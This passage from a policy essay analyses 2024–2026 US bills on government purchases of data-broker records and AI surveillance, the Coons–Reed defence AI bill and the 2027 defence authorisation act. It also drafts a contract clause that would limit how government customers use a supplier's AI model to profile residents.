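The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would bar law enforcement and intelligence agencies from getting people's records from a broker "in exchange for anything of value" and require them to get a court order instead. Representative Warren Davidson's version passed the House on 17 April 2024 by 219 votes to 199, with support from both parties, but the Senate never voted on it. Senator Ron Wyden's companion bill went to the Judiciary Committee in July 2023, according to ProPublica's *Bills Similar to S.1265 in Other Congresses*, and it stayed there.

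Under that Act, the FBI could not have bought the city's records. But the Act restricted buying, not analysis, so the FBI could still have profiled residents from data it already held. The Act might not have covered a military headquarters at all, because a headquarters is arguably neither a law enforcement agency nor one of the 18 intelligence agencies.

Two House bills of 2026 contain new versions. The Protect Liberty and End Warrantless Surveillance Act was introduced on 5 March and is still in committee, according to BillTrack50's page on the bill (2026). Davidson introduced the *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* a week later with three Democrats, Zoe Lofgren, Pramila Jayapal and Sara Jacobs. Wyden's Senate version of that bill was in the Judiciary Committee with no vote scheduled, according to ModernAction's bill tracker, *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026*.

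The Davidson–Lofgren bill deals with problems that a ban on purchases alone would not. If the FBI bought the city's records anyway, it could not use them, or any evidence derived from them, in court. If it bought a worldwide file that happened to include the city, it would have to "exhaust all reasonable means" to remove the protected records before using the file. It would also have to design its searches to avoid those records.

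The bill is weaker on local police, who could keep buying data if they published a yearly report on what they spent, the kinds of data they got and roughly how many people it covered. The bill may also leave a gap for AI. It generally bars FBI staff from searching personal data for records about "particular" people without a court order, consent or a threat to those people's safety. A program that profiles every resident in turn is not obviously searching for "particular" people, so if the FBI had obtained the city's records in some permitted way, its lawyers could argue that the ban didn't cover the profiling.

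On 14 April, Davidson also tried to amend the Section 702 renewal bill to close what he called a loophole that lets the federal government buy Americans' data from brokers (Rep. Warren Davidson's office, 2026). Congress enacted neither the amendment nor the other proposed limits on purchases, as Resch recounts, and Section 702 lapsed in June.

Two other House bills take different approaches. The *Surveillance Accountability Act* (2026), from Republicans Thomas Massie and Lauren Boebert, would require a warrant for all searches that "significantly impinge on the privacy or security of a person". It would also let people sue over violations of their Fourth Amendment rights, which might give the city's residents a remedy that no AI contract gives them. Biometric Update reports that the bill targets data brokers, facial recognition and licence-plate readers, among other tools. Its weakness is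 the word "significantly", because an agency would be the first to decide whether its own profiling met that standard. The bill went to the House Judiciary Committee in April.

The PRIVACY Act, announced in July by Republican Rep. Keith Self's office (2026), would require federal law enforcement to get a warrant before searching surveillance data collected by state and local systems. Without a warrant, the FBI could not replace the purchased records with a year of the city's own licence-plate scans, but the bill would not stop the purchase.

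### What the agencies say against a ban

The Biden administration opposed the 2024 Act, arguing that the exceptions were too narrow to be workable and that foreign adversaries and private companies could still buy the same data. Police organisations also opposed it, because they use purchased data to find suspects and missing people.

The point about foreign adversaries is somewhat weaker now. A week after the House vote, President Biden signed a separate law that forbids brokers to sell Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies they control, though a determined buyer could still use a middleman. Private companies' access was never a very good argument for police access, because advertisers don't have the power to arrest people.

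The objection about early leads is stronger. Investigators often want location data because they don't yet have a suspect, and without one they may struggle to show probable cause. After *Chatrie*, the police can still ask a magistrate for a geofence warrant, although the standard for granting one is unsettled. Intelligence agencies have a harder problem, because some of the threats they look for, such as a foreign government cultivating an official, may not yet involve a crime.

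These are reasons for emergency exceptions and perhaps for a special court procedure for intelligence work. They are much weaker reasons for allowing the city profiles, since an agency following a lead rarely needs to know where 300,000 people worship. Laperruque and Ringrose want Congress to pass the Act because they expect the courts to take years to settle the matter.

### Military AI and the defence bill

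In June 2026, Democratic Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*. It would forbid the secretary of defense from using AI without a warrant based on probable cause for the "monitoring, tracking, profiling, or targeting" of people believed to be in the United States. It would also forbid any unconstitutional "collection, querying, or analysis" of information about them, "regardless of the origin of the data used".

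Most of this wording fits the city case well. It names profiling, covers groups as well as individuals, and protects a foreign student as much as a citizen. It also applies whether the Pentagon bought the records or already had them. But the sentence ends with an exception for "activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law". If the purchase and the profiling are lawful now, a Pentagon lawyer could argue the exception covers both.

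The exception could be read more narrowly, as protecting only what some law positively authorises, because an activity that no law mentions is not obviously "in accordance with" any *provision* of law. A court might prefer this reading because the other one leaves the ban with almost no effect. But the same subsection opens by exempting anything "provided in another statute", so the closing exception must add something, and the Pentagon could argue that it adds activities authorised by executive orders and its own rules. Congress could remove the doubt by deleting the closing exception. The sponsors' summary, Coons and Reed's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026*, describes the bill as prohibiting mass surveillance of people inside the country and does not mention the exception.

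On weapons, the bill would ban lethal force by autonomous systems "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The phrase comes from Directive 3000.09, and putting it in statute would make the requirement harder to drop but not much clearer. The two "levels of human judgment" the bill defines are levels of risk, low and high, and it does not say how long an officer must spend on a target at either level. The bill also exempts a weapon that nobody continuously monitors if the secretary finds it safer than supervised alternatives and notifies Congress, and no defence committee objects within 30 days.

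Other Democratic senators, including Mark Kelly, Adam Schiff and Kirsten Gillibrand, introduced bills around the same week. Kelly's bill (S. 4682) deals with human judgment in autonomous weapons, Schiff's (the HALO Act) with design and safety rules for such weapons, and Gillibrand's (S. 4656) with the Pentagon's use of AI more generally. All three went to the Armed Services Committee.

The committee put a version of these limits into its draft of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2027, the yearly law that sets policy for the Pentagon. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft largely follows the Coons–Reed bill, includes substantial parts of Kelly's, and is less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) says the draft would ban using AI to monitor,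 track, profile or target individuals in the United States.

The draft would also require weapons to record how they select targets, and would create a database of failures and near misses. Such records could have helped establish whether AI played a part in the strike on the Minab school. But the office that would have to test the systems faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

The Senate committee approved its version of the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act by 18 votes to 9, according to Small Wars Journal, and Senator Roger Wicker reported it to the Senate as S. 4784 on 15 June. The House draft did not strengthen the rules on human oversight of autonomous weapons, says Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. By mid-October the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia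 Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). On 8 December the House posted a new text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. It appears to be the two chambers' compromise, but it is unclear whether it keeps the Senate committee's limits on AI.

The table applies four of the proposals to the city profiles, depending on who wants them.

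| Proposal | FBI buys the records | Military headquarters buys them | City police buy them | Agency profiles residents from records it already holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act (2024) | Forbidden | Possibly allowed | Forbidden | Mostly allowed |
| Davidson–Lofgren bill | Forbidden | Unclear | Allowed, with a yearly report | Restricted, but "particular" leaves a gap |
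| Davidson's Section 702 amendment | Forbidden | Apparently forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Coons–Reed bill | Not covered | Purchase allowed, but profiling with AI forbidden unless the exception applies | Not covered | Pentagon only: forbidden unless the exception applies |

No single bill covers the whole case. The Davidson–Lofgren bill mainly restricts getting the data, and the Coons–Reed bill restricts what the Pentagon's AI may do with it, so the two would complement each other fairly well.

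### Contract wording that relies less on the law

A supplier can use the better parts of these bills in its contracts without waiting for a vote. The most useful change is to describe the forbidden conduct and state that it is banned *even where the law permits it*. OpenAI's March sentences describe the conduct but lack this statement.

A contract will still refer to the law in places, for example when it mentions a warrant. Those references should mean the law as it stood on the day of signing, plus any later changes that make it stricter, so that a ruling like *Chatrie* would still apply.

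The ban on surveillance should explicitly include analysis, because the government does not count searching its own records as surveillance. It should also cover results that the customer ought to expect, even if they are not its stated purpose. Otherwise an agency could feed a whole city's records into the model, say it was looking for foreign visitors, and call the residents' profiles incidental.

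A purpose limit, like the scope-of-work licence that GSA adopted for civilian buyers, excludes harmful uses that nobody thought to name. Notice and audit rights give the supplier a way to find out what the customer is doing. A short clause could combine all of these:

1. The customer may use the system only for the work described in the order. This clause prevails over any broader permission in the contract.
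2. The customer shall not use the system to collect, search, combine or analyse personal data, from any source, if it intends or should reasonably expect the result to identify, track, profile or score protected persons. This applies even where the law permits the use. A protected person is a US person anywhere, or anyone in the United States.
3. Paragraph 2 does not apply to a named person covered by a warrant or court order based on probable cause, to an emergency that threatens life, or to the removal of protected persons' data from a dataset. It also does not apply to staff, applicants or patients whose records the customer needs in order to employ or treat them.
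4. References to law mean the law on the date of signing. Later changes count only where they are stricter.
5. The customer shall give 14 days' notice of any new kind of use (or, in an emergency, notice within three days afterwards), keep logs for two years, and let an independent auditor with a security clearance inspect them. The supplier may suspend a disputed use, but not the rest of the service, until the parties settle the dispute.

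In the city case, this clause and a bare legality term give different answers at almost every step.

| Step or argument | Bare legality term | Sample clause |
|---|---|---|
| The agency buys the records | Allowed | Not covered, because the clause governs only use of the AI system |
| The model profiles all the residents | Probably allowed | Forbidden |
| "We already held the records, so this is not surveillance" | A good argument | Irrelevant, because analysis counts whatever the source |
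| "We were only looking for foreign visitors" | May help the agency | Fails, because foreign visitors in the city are protected too and the residents' profiles were predictable |
| A new executive order drops the agency's internal limits | The limits disappear | No change |
| The supplier suspects a breach | It has to find its own evidence | The auditor can inspect the logs |

The last of these depends on complete logs. An officer who disguised the locations might still get past an auditor who saw only the prompts, so the auditor would also need to see how the agency got the data.

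### What the clause would cost the customer

The clause would block some investigations that most people would support. Suppose someone is selling the patrol times of a naval base to a foreign government. Investigators want the model to compare the movements of everyone who works near the gate, but they have no named suspect and so no warrant that fits paragraph 3. They would have to use human analysts until they had such a warrant. The supplier could add an exception for counterintelligence at the customer's own sites, but the customer's lawyers could try to interpret each new exception more broadly than the supplier intended.

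Foreign intelligence work would become slower. Almost any large overseas dataset includes data on some Americans, so an analyst would have to filter it first. Removing phones located in the United States is fairly simple, and the Defense Intelligence Agency did it for its own purchases. Identifying an American on holiday in Istanbul is much harder, and a careful agency might give up useful data because it could not be sure it had removed every American. The words "should reasonably expect" reduce this problem, since an agency that had filtered properly would have a good defence if data on a few Americans remained.

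The customer would also lose flexibility. A headquarters that wanted to use the model for a new kind of task would have to amend the order and might wait two weeks. If the supplier wrongly suspended a use, the customer would go without it until the dispute was settled. Judge Katsas worried about a model shutting down in the middle of an operation. Limiting suspension to the disputed use reduces that danger but does not remove it. The parties could reduce it further by agreeing on an arbitrator with a security clearance who had to decide within a few days.

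Audits create a security risk. Two years of logs would show what an intelligence staff was looking for, which would be useful to a foreign spy, and the auditor is one more person who could leak them. Paragraph 4 would also give the agency's lawyers extra work, because some new rules are stricter in one respect and looser in another. For example, an order might shorten the time an agency can keep data but let more people search it, and the parties could easily disagree about whether that order counted under paragraph 4.

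These drawbacks are probably small for a civilian agency that wants help with documents. They would be much larger for the Pentagon, which could not accept the clause without departing from Hegseth's January order. The right to suspend also conflicts with Trump's June memorandum on companies that block military AI. If only one supplier asked for the clause, it would probably lose the contract to a rival.

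A supplier that won the clause still could not control how the agency used other software. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only some months behind the leading closed ones. An agency could run one on its own computers and profile the city's residents with no supplier to notify and no outside auditor. Only a statute restricting the analysis itself would cover that use.
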